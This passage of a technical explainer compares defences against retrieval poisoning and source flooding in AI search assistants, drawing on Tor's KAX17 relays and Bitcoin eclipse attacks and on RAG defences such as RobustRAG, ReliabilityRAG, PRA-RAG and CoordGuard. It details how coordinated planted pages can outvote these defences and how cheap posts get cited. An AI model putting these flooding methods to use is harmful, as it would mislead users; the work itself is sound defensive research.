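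A malicious operator won't declare which relays it runs. According to The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays*, nusenu traced a group called KAX17 back to 2017. At its peak, KAX17 ran more than 900 of Tor's 9,000 to 10,000 relays. It gave no contact details and spread the relays across more than 50 separately run networks, so the rule about network ranges rarely constrained it. At one point, a user had a 16% chance of entering Tor through a KAX17 relay, a 35% chance of using one in the middle and up to a 5% chance of leaving through one. Tor favours relays with more bandwidth, so these chances are not proportional to the number of relays.

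If all three figures were true at the same time and users picked relays independently, KAX17 would have controlled both ends of up to 0.8% of circuits (0.16 × 0.05) and the first two positions in 5.6% (0.16 × 0.35). If the group had declared its relays as a family, both percentages would have been zero.

In December 2020 Tor staff noticed dozens of relays joining at exactly midnight on the first of the month and then slowly disappearing, but they suspected a software bug (gk, 2022, *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network*). In September 2021 they removed some relays that seemed to have one operator but no declared family, and similar ones kept replacing them. An anonymous tip in October led them to the larger group. In November Tor announced that it had removed about 600 relays, but said it had no evidence that they had attacked anyone (Koppen, 2021, *Recent rejection of relays*).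 Nobody has publicly identified the operator.

gk's account blames thin monitoring, a lack of trust between staff and volunteers, and above all an organisation that was not set up to do this work. KAX17 even took part in the debate. The Record reports that its operator used an email address from some early relays to join a Tor mailing list and argue against removing its servers.

Tor could verify relay operators' identities in advance, but *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (2016) explains that an identity-checking authority would put off operators who value their privacy, slow the network's growth and concentrate trust in one place. The open web has similar reasons for allowing anonymous publishing. Instead of checking identities, Tor staff look for shared behaviour among hidden groups of relays, and a Tor Project planning document describes relay restart times as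 a valuable hint.

Perry (2025), in *Relaxing Path Restrictions in Arti*, argues that Tor's restrictions stop only honest relays from matching traffic, because malicious operators don't declare their relay families and spread their relays across network ranges. He also shows that the restrictions leak information, because a user keeps the same first relay for a long time and cannot leave Tor through any relay in its family. A website that recognises the user over many visits can notice which relays never appear and work out the first one. His proposal, which is still open, would drop the restrictions between the first and last relays but keep them for the middle relay, so that leaked logs from one honest operator still could not reveal a whole circuit.

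### Bitcoin's network groups

A Bitcoin node (a computer that keeps its own copy of the payment record) gets information about new payments only from the nodes it connects to. An attacker who controlled all of those nodes could show it a false record in which a buyer appears to have paid with coins that were actually spent elsewhere. Nobody registers nodes, so the software uses their addresses to estimate whether they are run separately. Bitcoin Core, the most widely used program, makes each of its regular outgoing connections to a different network group, which by default is a /16 range for IPv4 addresses.

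In 2015 Heilman, Kendler, Zohar and Goldberg showed how to get round this rule in *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network*. At the time, each node made eight outgoing connections and used 64 buckets to store the addresses of nodes it had reached before. Addresses from any one /16 range could go into at most four of those buckets.

1. An attacker with addresses in s ranges gets up to 4s random draws from the 64 buckets, and each draw misses a given bucket with probability 63/64.
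2. It can therefore expect to reach 64 × (1 − (63/64)^(4s)) buckets. For 32 ranges that is about 55 of the 64, or 87%.
3. If the attacker fills those buckets and the node picks addresses at random, the chance that all eight connections go to the attacker is 0.87⁸, or about a third.

The Bitcoin node favoured addresses it had seen recently, so the attacker could improve its odds by keeping its own addresses fresh. The attacker filled a second list with useless addresses, waited for the node to restart, and then took all the incoming connection slots, which the rule on network groups didn't cover. Bitcoin's developers responded with more buckets and random selection, among other changes. These two changes made the attack harder, but an attacker with addresses in many ranges, such as the owner of a network of hijacked home computers, could still look like many separate parties.

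The Erebus attack, which Tran, Choi and colleagues published in 2020, needs no such computers. The attacker is a large network that carries other networks' traffic. It picks real or unused addresses whose traffic to the victim would pass through it, and adds these addresses, which span many network groups, to the victim's lists. When the victim connects to one of them, the attacker intercepts the traffic and answers in its place. The researchers estimated that this would take five or six weeks and about 520 bits per second for each target. The attack uses no false routes, so systems that monitor for them do not detect it.

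Since 2020 Bitcoin Core has had an option to group addresses by the organisation whose network announces them. This makes the Erebus attack harder, because one organisation may own hundreds of /16 ranges. But it doesn't remove the problem, because the attacker sits on the path to many organisations it doesn't own.

### Which lessons carry over to retrieval

| Rule | How it tells parties apart | Cost of one more identity | What an attacker could control underneath |
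| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's site limit | Inferred from domain names | A domain fee | A host or feed that many sites use |
| Certificate logs | Vetted list, with declared independence | A working log and a public application | Shared software, or the law of one country |
| Checks from several places | The authority picks its own locations | Attackers can't add any | Routes to several locations, or the domain's name servers |
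| Tor circuits | Declared families and inferred network ranges | A rented server in a new range | Hosting companies and the networks between relays |
| Bitcoin connections | Inferred network groups | An address in a new group, almost free for a large network | The paths to the other nodes |

The vetted list has the best record of these approaches, but it doesn't suit the open web. Chrome needs only a few log operators, and any of them can record a certificate for any website. A retrieval system answering a question about a water filter needs publishers who know about that filter, and most honest publishers would never apply to join a list. Vetting is practical for narrow subjects. For example, a defender could vet a few dozen testing laboratories and certification bodies, and accept a health claim about water filters only if at least one of them supports it.

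Chrome can refuse everything that fails its rule without blocking many honest websites, because their owners can easily get a second timestamp. A laboratory can't easily get another laboratory to repeat its test, so a strict quorum in a retrieval system rejects more true claims than Chrome's rule rejects honest websites.

When a certificate authority checks from several places, it chooses those places itself, so the number of identities an attacker owns doesn't matter. For claims that have an official record, a retrieval system can do something similar by checking a certification database it chose beforehand, instead of relying only on whatever pages its search returns.

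Tor is the closest match for websites, since anyone can join either cheaply and anonymously. Declarations will miss M just as they missed KAX17, so the defender needs staff who continually look for hidden operators. It should also expect innocent explanations for suspicious patterns, and objections from attackers when it removes their sites. Tor's trouble with leaks also applies here. If M tests which of its sites never appear together in an answer, it can learn which ones the defender has linked and replace them.

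Certificate authorities also had time to adjust to their rule. From March to September 2025 they had to run the remote checks but could issue a certificate even when the locations disagreed. The quorum then became binding, and the minimum number of locations has risen in steps since. A team that builds a retrieval system can likewise run its quorum for a few months without enforcing it and record which answers it would have blocked.

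## Combining sources so that a minority of operators cannot decide the answer

Caps and quorums control which pages the model reads and which claims the system accepts. A system can also change how the model reads the pages. When a model sees ten pages at once, one persuasive page can affect how it interprets the others. Several defences therefore have the model read the pages separately, or compare them in small groups, and then combine the results so that a few bad pages can't decide the answer. Most of these methods have a mathematical guarantee that holds only while the attacker controls a minority of the retrieved passages. Source flooding breaks that condition, and grouping the pages by operator first can restore it.

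### Answering from each group of passages alone

The idea comes from RobustRAG, a method that Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, call "isolate-then-aggregate".

1. The system splits the retrieved passages into groups that have no passage in common. In the simplest case, each passage is its own group.
2. The model answers the question once per group, seeing only that group. A planted passage can then affect only its own group's answer.
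3. The system combines the separate answers.

RobustRAG can do the third step in two ways. One extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that occur in many answers, and asks the model to write a final answer from them. The other combines the groups' predictions for each next word.

The keyword version works for much the same reason as a quorum. If the attacker controls two groups and the system keeps only keywords that occur in at least three answers, a keyword that only the attacker's pages support is dropped. Xiang and colleagues can certify the result only for questions where the honest answers agree strongly enough that no small number of planted passages could change the outcome.

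Reading pages in isolation can also miss an answer that depends on more than one page, as when one page names the cartridge inside the homeowner's filter and another gives test results for that cartridge. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object that RobustRAG needs every good passage to be sufficient by itself, and needs the search to return many such passages. Keywords also lose a lot of information when the answer is long. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) found that a small Llama model writing short biographies scored 56 out of 100 with RobustRAG and 73 without any defence.

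### Finding the largest set of pages that agree

ReliabilityRAG avoids the keyword problem by choosing whole pages and letting the model read the chosen ones together.

1. The model answers the question from each page alone. Pages that produce "I don't know" drop out.
2. A small language model trained to recognise contradictions compares every pair of answers.
3. The system draws a graph with one point per page and a line between any two pages whose answers contradict each other.
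4. It finds the largest set of pages with no line between any of them. If several sets tie, it takes the one with the higher-ranked pages.
5. The model reads that set and writes the final answer.

In the paper's example, pages 1, 2 and 3 form one such set and pages 1, 2 and 5 form another, so the system picks the first. Twenty pages have only about a million subsets, so a computer can check them all in milliseconds.

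If the contradiction checks are perfect, the honest pages don't contradict each other, so they form one valid set. A planted page contradicts every honest page, so a valid set that contains a planted page can't contain any honest ones. The largest valid set wins, so if fewer than half of the pages are planted, the system recovers exactly the honest ones. But by the same reasoning, M wins the homeowner's question, because M has six pages that agree and the honest side has four.

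Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for a checker that makes mistakes. If at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the checker's error rates are low enough, the chance that a planted page gets into the chosen set shrinks towards zero as the number of pages grows. The proof assumes that the checker's errors are independent from pair to pair, which is doubtful for six pages that one person wrote for the same purpose. In simulations where the checker missed 20 to 40% of real contradictions, the method still worked with up to about three planted pages in ten.

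These limits count only pages that address the question, which may be few. Shen and colleagues searched Google for the questions in three standard test collections and found that, on average, only 19 to 31% of the results contained the right answer word for word, or two to three pages in a set of ten. Most of the other pages yield "I don't know" and are dropped, so an attacker with three or four agreeing pages could already have a majority of those that remain. To get around this when testing attacks on several pages at once, the researchers replaced the irrelevant results with reworded copies of the relevant ones, so part of the honest majority in those tests consisted of duplicated content. On one collection, with four of ten pages attacked, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%.

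For larger retrieved sets, ReliabilityRAG picks two pages at random, favouring high-ranked ones, and has the model answer from that pair. It repeats this 20 times and looks for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers. If planted pages hold 10% of the total weight, a pair is clean (has no planted pages) with probability 0.9², or 0.81, and most of the 20 pairs will be clean at least 97.9% of the time. The bound requires clean pairs to be more likely than not, so it fails once planted pages hold about 29% of the weight.

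Using rank as a sign of reliability helps when the attacker can only reach low positions. In one test of the sampling version, a planted instruction succeeded about 22% of the time from the top position and 1% from position 50. Against an attacker who ranks first, this version did worse than RobustRAG. Rank is a weaker sign of reliability in a company's internal store, where it usually measures only similarity to the question, which an attacker can raise at will.

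### Looking for a majority among subsets

PRA-RAG, described by Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, works with embeddings and doesn't need the model to answer from each page.

1. The system forms every subset of a fixed size from the retrieved passages, for example every pair. If there are more than 200 subsets, it samples 200.
2. It represents each subset by joining the embeddings of its passages.
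3. It finds the subset that sits at the centre of the tightest cluster containing more than half of all subsets.
4. It averages the embeddings of the passages in that subset, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and passes the result to the model as context.

The method depends on clean subsets, those with no planted passage, being in the majority. Let k be the number of retrieved passages, t the number of planted ones, and j the subset size, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The condition is

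C(k − t, j) > ½ × C(k, j)

With ten passages and subsets of two, there are 45 subsets, so the clean ones must number at least 23.

| Planted passages among ten | Clean pairs out of 45 | Does the condition hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36 | Yes |
| 2 | 28 | Yes |
| 3 | 21 | No |
| 6 | 6 | No |

Three planted passages in ten are a minority, yet they appear in more than half of the pairs. For most subsets of a large set to stay clean, the attacker's share must be below about 29% for pairs and 21% for subsets of three. The paper's default experiment uses eight passages in subsets of three, with one planted passage. That leaves 35 clean subsets out of 56, and a second planted passage would leave only 20.

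In that default setting, PRA-RAG lowered attack success on one collection from 46% to 1% with the model Mistral-7B. Attack success was also 2% or less with twenty passages, four of them planted, even though only 28% of the subsets of five are clean and the condition for its proof fails. The condition is therefore sufficient for the proof, but the defence can still work without it. However, those planted passages were a minority, and their embeddings stood apart from the honest ones. A careful flood may supply a majority of the passages, with embeddings close to the honest ones.

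The guarantee limits how far the combined embedding can move when the attacker changes t passages, but it does not directly limit how much the answer can change. For Mistral-7B on the collection above, the limit averaged an angle of about 70 degrees. For Vicuna-7B it was about 100 degrees, which leaves room for a very different meaning. To connect the limit to the choice of clean passages, the proof also assumes that subsets with a planted passage lie measurably apart from most clean subsets. Tan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that without such a gap, no method based on geometry can guarantee a clean choice.

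### Two related methods: RAGSentinel and RAGPart

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) feeds the question to a small separate model, once alone and once with each retrieved passage. It records how each passage changes the model's hidden state (the internal numbers that represent what it has read) and subtracts the change common to all the passages. It then finds a centre of the remaining changes that a minority of outliers can't move far, and keeps the passages nearest to it, up to half of the total. Quan and colleagues prove that this leaves only honest passages if fewer than half are planted, the honest ones cluster together, and the planted ones lie apart from them. In the homeowner's case, the centre would probably fall among M's six reviews, and the five passages kept could all be M's.

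RAGPart acts earlier, during retrieval, and votes between versions of the same document. It cuts each document into fragments, averages the embeddings of different combinations of fragments, searches once with each combination, and keeps the documents that turn up most often. This weakens an attack that hides a few chosen words in a document to make it rank highly, because most combinations dilute those words. It assumes that only a few fragments of a document are poisoned, but M's reviews are on topic from beginning to end, so all their fragments would rank well.

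### What happens when the attacker holds the majority

Shen and colleagues state the shared assumption that planted pages are far fewer than retrieved ones, since otherwise "a robust and accurate defense is fundamentally impossible". Flooding targets this assumption, and the system may get no warning when it fails. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) had a panel of models answer from the same retrieved pages and measured how much the models agreed. Agreement was 94% with no planted pages, fell to 84% when planted pages made up 80% of the context, and rose to 96% when they made up all of it. In that last case, the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

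The strongest model on the panel sometimes gave the right answer or detected that the evidence conflicted, but two smaller models outvoted it. Giving its vote more weight made these splits trigger a new search, but that search discarded the one clean document because the system by then rated the planted ones as more trustworthy.

The CoordGuard study by Li and colleagues measured how often an attacker gets a majority and how these defences perform when that happens. For each of 1,000 questions, the researchers wrote three passages that supported the same false answer in different words, and the system retrieved five passages. Over four retrieval runs, it retrieved at least one planted passage for 94.1% of the questions and all three, a majority of the five, for 52.9%.

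RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG gave identical answers throughout this test because, with short answers, both amount to choosing the most common answer. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against them, counting only questions where at least one planted passage reached the model.

| Planted passages among the five | Attack success against RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.8% |
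| 2 | 51.9% |
| 3 | 59.1% |

In a separate test without a defence, attack success rose only from 48% to 58% as the number of planted passages went from one to three. Voting therefore seems to halve the success of a single planted passage, barely affect two, and do nothing against three. This comparison is rough, because questions where only one planted passage was retrieved may differ from the rest. Two planted passages out of five, though a minority, could still be the largest group that agreed, because the other passages often gave no answer or several different ones.

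CoordGuard, the researchers' own defence, is the cluster filter compared with caps earlier. It treats agreement as a warning sign and uses four steps to choose what to delete.

1. For each pair of passages, it multiplies their similarity to each other by the lower of their two similarities to the question.
2. It compares these values with what is typical for the question and links the pairs that stand out.
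3. It scores each linked group by how similar its members are, how relevant they are, and how many there are.
4. It deletes the group with the highest score. A milder version does this only if the score is unusually high compared with scores on honest searches.

| Method | Correct answers without an attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieved passages at all | 15.5% | – |
| No defence | 32.8% | 57.6% |
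| RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG | 21.6% | 51.2% |
| CoordGuard, always deleting | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, milder version | 31.5% | 33.1% |

Always deleting stops most of the attacks but loses most of the benefit of searching, since the model answers 15.5% of the questions correctly from memory. The milder version keeps nearly all of the accuracy but lets through twice as many attacks. On 61% of the questions where the attack had succeeded, always deleting only led to a different wrong answer.

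The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the questions. On HotpotQA, a collection whose questions require facts from several documents, always deleting lowered attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

The main test somewhat favoured the attacker, because the researchers put the planted passages straight into the list of candidates for the final ranking. When the passages also had to get through the first keyword search, at least one reached the model for 76.6% of the questions and all three for 19.9%. The attack still succeeded on 51.3% of the questions it reached, compared with 41.7% under the two voting methods and 17.8% under CoordGuard. When Li and colleagues had the attacker write several candidate passages and choose those with the lowest group score, success against CoordGuard rose from 18.0% to 21.9%. Planted passages that were less similar to each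 other succeeded more often, at 29.0%.

A defence that removes passages because they agree will sometimes remove correct answers. TRACE, a detector from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, raises an alarm when the same words strongly influence the model in several passages. It wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary honest searches and 39% of those where at least three passages directly supported the right answer. In about four fifths of the latter false alarms, the answer it attributed to the attacker was the right one. That test covered only 17 questions, but it fits Bara's proof about what reports alone can reveal. CoordGuard's results are probably close to the tradeoff a builder should expect without information about operators.

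### Grouping by operator first

The voting methods can use that information with a small change. RobustRAG already allows groups of several passages, so a system can put all of one operator's pages into one group and get one answer from each group. For the homeowner's question, M's six reviews then produce one answer, and the other four operators produce one each. ReliabilityRAG can build its graph from the same five answers. The largest consistent set is now the laboratory, the magazine, the utility and the plumber, and the model writes its answer from their pages.

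The same change makes PRA-RAG's condition hold. Five operators form ten pairs, and six of those pairs leave M out, so clean pairs are in the majority. The margin is thin, however, because every review that the defender fails to link to M adds to the total number of pairs, while the number of clean pairs stays at six.

| How the defender groups the ten pages | Units | Units that M controls | Clean pairs | Does the condition hold? |
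| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each page separately | 10 | 6 | 6 of 45 | No |
| By operator, all six reviews linked | 5 | 1 | 6 of 10 | Yes |
| By operator, five reviews linked | 6 | 2 | 6 of 15 | No |
| By operator, three reviews linked | 8 | 4 | 6 of 28 | No |

A single missed link breaks the condition, even though honest operators still outnumber the attacker's apparent operators four to two. A quorum of three would have tolerated the same mistake. With pairs, the condition requires at least four honest operators if the attacker appears as one operator, six if it appears as two, and eight if it appears as three. Wrongly merging honest operators can also break the condition. If the defender treats the magazine and the utility as one operator, three honest units remain, and only three of the six pairs are clean.

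Subsets of one tolerate more attacker units because they require only an ordinary majority, so four units against two would pass. But smaller subsets give a looser limit on how far the combined embedding can move. In tests by Tan and colleagues, going from three passages per subset to five tightened that limit by about a fifth for Mistral-7B. A builder who expects to miss some of the attacker's sites should choose smaller subsets despite the looser limit.

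The guarantee now depends on correct grouping. The proofs take the number of attacker-controlled units as given and do not check whether two units secretly belong to one operator. Tan and colleagues tested subsets of passages, so applying their condition to operators is an inference. The counting carries over exactly, but the rest may not, because an operator's six pages, for example, must be reduced to a single embedding or answer, and averaging them could blur what they say. Before relying on the grouped version, a builder should test it against the ungrouped one with a realistic share of wrong links. Pages that share an origin also need merging, as with a quorum.

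### Accuracy and model calls

The methods differ most in how often they call the main language model, which is usually the slowest and most expensive step. The table assumes ten retrieved passages and one group per passage. The accuracy figures come from different studies, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Calls to the main model | Additional work | Correct answers without an attack |
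| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 11 | Keyword counting | 58.4% falls to 51.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 11 | 45 contradiction checks by a small model | 58.4% rises to 60.2% |
| PRA-RAG | 1 | Embedding and comparing subsets | 61% falls to 60% |
| RAGSentinel | 1 | 11 passes through a small model | Close to undefended |
| CoordGuard, always deleting | 1 | Embedding the passages | 32.8% falls to 19.2% |

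RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG did much better here than in the test by Li and colleagues, where both lost about 11 points. Li and colleagues used a simplified version that picks the most common short answer, whereas the full ReliabilityRAG has the model read the selected pages again. One test also drew its passages from a fixed collection and the other from Google results. Results vary by model too. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, RobustRAG raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on one collection from 61% to 67% but lowered Vicuna-7B's from 67% to 48%. Published figures are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a particular product will lose.

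More calls don't always make answers much slower, because the system can run them at the same time. ReliabilityRAG took a median of 0.61 seconds per question with ten passages, compared with 0.17 seconds for the undefended model. Tan and colleagues measured about 27 seconds for RobustRAG and 6 for PRA-RAG on the same questions. PRA-RAG's time rises quickly, to 68 seconds with sixteen passages if it checks every subset, though sampling cut this to 11. CoordGuard added about 33 milliseconds. RAGPart needs no extra calls, but it has to store a separate index for every combination of fragments.

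Grouping by operator makes the voting methods safer and means they need fewer model calls. The homeowner's question takes six calls instead of eleven, five for the separate answers and one for the final answer. Shen and colleagues suggest using a smaller model for the separate answers, which would reduce computation further, but they warn that it may miss subtler attacks.

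## Checking for dependence on one search index, platform or model

Grouping pages by operator and origin does not account for the systems that found and read them. The testing laboratory, the magazine, the utility and the plumber are separate operators, but the assistant may have found all four pages through one search index and read them with one language model. If the index drops pages or the model misreads them, all four are affected at once. A defender therefore also has to trace how each page reached the answer.

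### The search indexes behind the assistants

Few companies run a search index that covers most of the web. Brave (2026) counts only three in the West: Google's, Microsoft's Bing and its own, which it sells access to. Companies that build AI assistants typically buy results from one of these, or from firms that automatically copy Google's results pages.

In *Grounding at scale*, a June 2026 post, Microsoft claims that its grounding layer, the software that finds web pages for a model, already powers most of the world's major AI assistants, including Copilot and ChatGPT. Microsoft now sells this service to other developers as Web IQ, which it built on Bing's index. Brave says it supplies most of the ten leading language models, and that some of them use no other index. If the two companies mean roughly the same ten, at least two of the ten buy from both.

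Google's developer documentation connects Gemini to Google Search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Which Data Sources Should You Care About For AI Search?* Brave names Cohere, Mistral, Perplexity and You.com as customers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Brave Sells Its Search Index To AI*. For Claude, the best evidence is Anthropic's supplier list. A July 2026 copy archived by ConductAtlas (2026) lists Brave Search as a web search supplier for all Anthropic products and TurboPuffer as one for most of them.

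ChatGPT's search suppliers are the hardest to identify. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, the product may send queries to Bing, except in healthcare workspaces. But OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026), which covers companies that handle customer data, includes Microsoft only for cloud infrastructure and names no search supplier. Peec, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI search, concluded in September 2026 that ChatGPT combines OpenAI's own index with at least eight outside suppliers, some of which scrape Google. A defender who relied on published supplier lists would have missed most of the suppliers Peec reported.

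Suppose a builder sends each question to two search tools and trusts a claim more if both return it. If M's page has a 10% chance of ranking well in each of two unrelated indexes, it will appear in both about 1% of the time. If both tools query the same index, it could appear in both up to 10% of the time, at which point the second tool adds no evidence. An honest page missing from that index will also be missing from both tools' results.

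Separate indexes can have the same gaps. Brave's crawler doesn't identify itself to websites, and it reads only pages that Google's crawler is allowed to read. If the testing laboratory blocks Google's crawler, its report will be missing from Brave too.

Different tools can still be worth having. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, gave one GPT-5.4 agent 100 hard questions with each of three search tools. It answered 25 correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl, but 44 questions were answered correctly with at least one tool. If the tools had been interchangeable, that total would have been close to 26. Some of the gain may be luck, since three attempts with one tool would probably also cover more questions than one attempt. A working system would also have to choose among the three answers without an answer key, so 44 is an upper limit on its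 score.

A builder can test from outside whether a tool relies on an undisclosed search index. In *Anthropic Trust Center*, Willison (2025) asked Claude to search for pelican facts and found that its ten cited results exactly matched Brave's results for the same search. Peec chose a website with no search traffic and asked only ChatGPT about it on certain days. Google's traffic report for the site showed a spike on those days, so ChatGPT's queries were apparently reaching Google. A builder could also publish a page that admits Bing's crawler but blocks Google's. A tool that returns text from this page does not rely on Google or Brave alone.

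### What low overlap between engines proves

Many people check whether two search systems are independent by comparing the pages they return. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of URLs in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average similarity between source lists was 0.18 for AI Overviews and Google Search, 0.16 for Gemini and Google Search, and 0.11 for AI Overviews and Gemini. The lists averaged about nine sources, so lists from two systems typically shared two or three URLs. Chance variation explains only part of the difference, because two runs of the same query on the same system had a similarity of 0.46 for Gemini, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.78 for Google Search.

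One company runs all three systems, although these numbers make them look independent. A single index can produce such numbers. If two products each pick nine pages at random from the same 45 candidates, they will share 1.8 pages on average, a similarity of about 0.11. With 30 candidates, the similarity is about 0.18.

ChatGPT and Copilot are an even clearer case, since Microsoft says it supplies both. In June 2026, *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared the pages that four AI search products cited for the same 15 questions about marketing software. ChatGPT and Copilot had a similarity of 0.003, and they had no URL in common in 11 of 12 comparisons. Google and Perplexity overlapped more, at 0.017. This is a small test on one narrow subject, and ChatGPT has other suppliers, but it shows that two products can share a supplier and still cite almost entirely different pages.

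A low score also doesn't show whether the pages come from independent authors. If one engine returns three of M's reviews and another returns the other three, the similarity is zero even though M supplied all six. Two different URLs may also carry the same news agency story. Low overlap therefore shows only that one planted page is unlikely to reach both systems, though high overlap is good evidence of a common index.

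Low overlap between searches suggests that each misses many relevant pages. Chang and Zhang use a method from biology for estimating animal populations from repeated catches. Suppose two searches each find nine relevant pages, with two in common, so that each finds seven that the other does not. If a page that one search finds is at least as likely as any other relevant page to turn up in the second, the number that both missed is at least 7 × 7 ÷ 2, or about 24. The true number could be much higher, because neither search can find a page that its index lacks. There may therefore be more honest operators on a subject than one search finds, and a second search that finds more of them makes a quorum easier to reach.

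This may help least in data voids. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared Google with four AI search systems on 216 questions, half about popular products or companies and half about obscure ones. The AI systems' sources overlapped little with Google's, but on the obscure half, the AI systems relied on a concentrated set of shared sources.

### How concentrated the cited sites are

Platforms such as YouTube and Reddit are also providers, as is a publisher with a hundred titles. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of how much AI search depends on them. It covers 17,211 citations from ten AI search products. Each product's 20 most-cited domains received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations, depending on the product. These lists differed a good deal between products, with an average similarity of 0.20, and Chinese and English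 products formed largely separate networks.

Anyone can write on many of these sites. Of 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited domains, 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or showed no review delay. Liu and colleagues then published articles about a concept they had invented, and eight of the ten products cited the articles within seven days. In tests on other subjects with little competition, one article on a favoured platform did better than more than 20 similar posts elsewhere. A self-hosted blog was still uncited after a week, even with 40 posts.

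For M, one account on the right platform may therefore be worth more than six domains. Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. It published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, and one AI search product cited a post within the hour. (This was a single purchase, so it gives no success rate.)

Other audits find a similar pattern, with a few heavily cited sites and many rarely cited ones. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that the top 25 domains received 30% of ChatGPT's citations, 28% of Gemini's, 32% of Perplexity's and 16% of Copilot's. For each product, between 72% and 88% of the cited domains appeared at most twice.

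Totals like these can hide concentration in what one person sees. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that, overall, ChatGPT's links sent people to a less concentrated set of websites than Google's did. But among households that had followed at least five or ten links, each household's ChatGPT visits were more concentrated than its Google visits. An audit should therefore examine one question at a time.

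One company can also run the index, the platform and the model, as Google does when Gemini answers from a YouTube video it found through Google Search. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews cited YouTube and other Google sites more often than ordinary Google Search did.

Publishers' choices also narrow the evidence. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 well-known publishers that Google Search and AI Overviews each retrieved for at least 20 queries but that Gemini never cited. They include Reuters, the BBC, *Nature* and *Consumer Reports*, and all of them block the crawler setting that governs Gemini's use of their content. If the consumer magazine did the same, the homeowner would have three honest operators instead of four, without any action by M.

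### Models that make the same mistakes

Builders often ask a second model to check the first, or take a vote among several. This catches an error only if the other models don't make the same one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the other leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

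Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised the rate of identical errors by about 2 percentage points, while having two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13 points. A builder who picks the best model from each company may therefore get a panel whose members tend to make the same errors, though more accurate models also make fewer errors overall.

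Some dependence between models is undocumented. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, but Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a connection. Comparing wrong answers can expose related models, just as it exposes websites that copy each other.

Later studies also found that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that they were sometimes confidently wrong in the same way, but the sample is too small to show how often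 this happens.

The right measure depends on how a builder uses the models. Kim and colleagues' rate leaves out questions that only one model gets wrong, which are the ones where a second model helps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the cases where both models give the same wrong answer by all the cases where at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each miss 20 questions out of 100, miss ten of the same ones, and give the same wrong answer on eight of those. Kim and colleagues' rate is 8/10, or 80%, while the 2026 paper's is 8/30, or 27%. If the second model is used only to check the first, it will approve 8 of the first model's 20 errors, or 40%.

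In all these tests, the models answered questions without retrieved pages. Models that read the same ten pages also share the same evidence. Two assistants from different companies can both make similar errors and buy search results from the same index.

### Drawing the supply chain for one question

An audit can start with the system's log for a single important question.

1. Record the rewritten queries, the search tools that received them, the pages that came back, the pages that the system discarded, and every model that read, checked or summarised something.
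2. Give each page a row. List its origin, its operator, the platform or host that publishes it, the index that found it, the program that extracted its text and the model that read it.
3. Fill in the index from contracts and supplier lists, then test it from outside. If it remains uncertain, assume that the tools use the same one.
4. Mark every name that appears in more than one row.
5. For each marked name, first delete all the rows that depend on it and apply the diversity rule again. Then restore the rows, switch all of them to the false claim, and apply the rule once more.

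The rule for the homeowner's question requires a quorum of three identified operators, which the laboratory, the magazine and the utility just meet. Suppose the assistant used two search tools that share one index, and the laboratory and the utility happen to use the same hosting company.

| Shared node | Honest pages that depend on it | If it leaves pages out | If it changes their text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
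| Forum | Plumber | Right answer | Right answer |
| Hosting company | Laboratory, utility | No answer | No answer |
| Search index | All four | No answer | Wrong answer |
| Reading model | All four | No answer | Wrong answer |

(The forum is in the table because many other pages on the web depend on it, even though only one of these does.)

If the index only leaves pages out, the quorum isn't met and the system refuses to answer. If it changes their text, three respected operators appear to support the false claim, so the claim passes. This is a real risk because Microsoft and Brave now sell passages of text, not just links. A provider can also serve an old passage without any attack. The *Search Engine Journal* article on Brave reports that when its writer looked up his own site, Brave showed a description he had replaced earlier that day.

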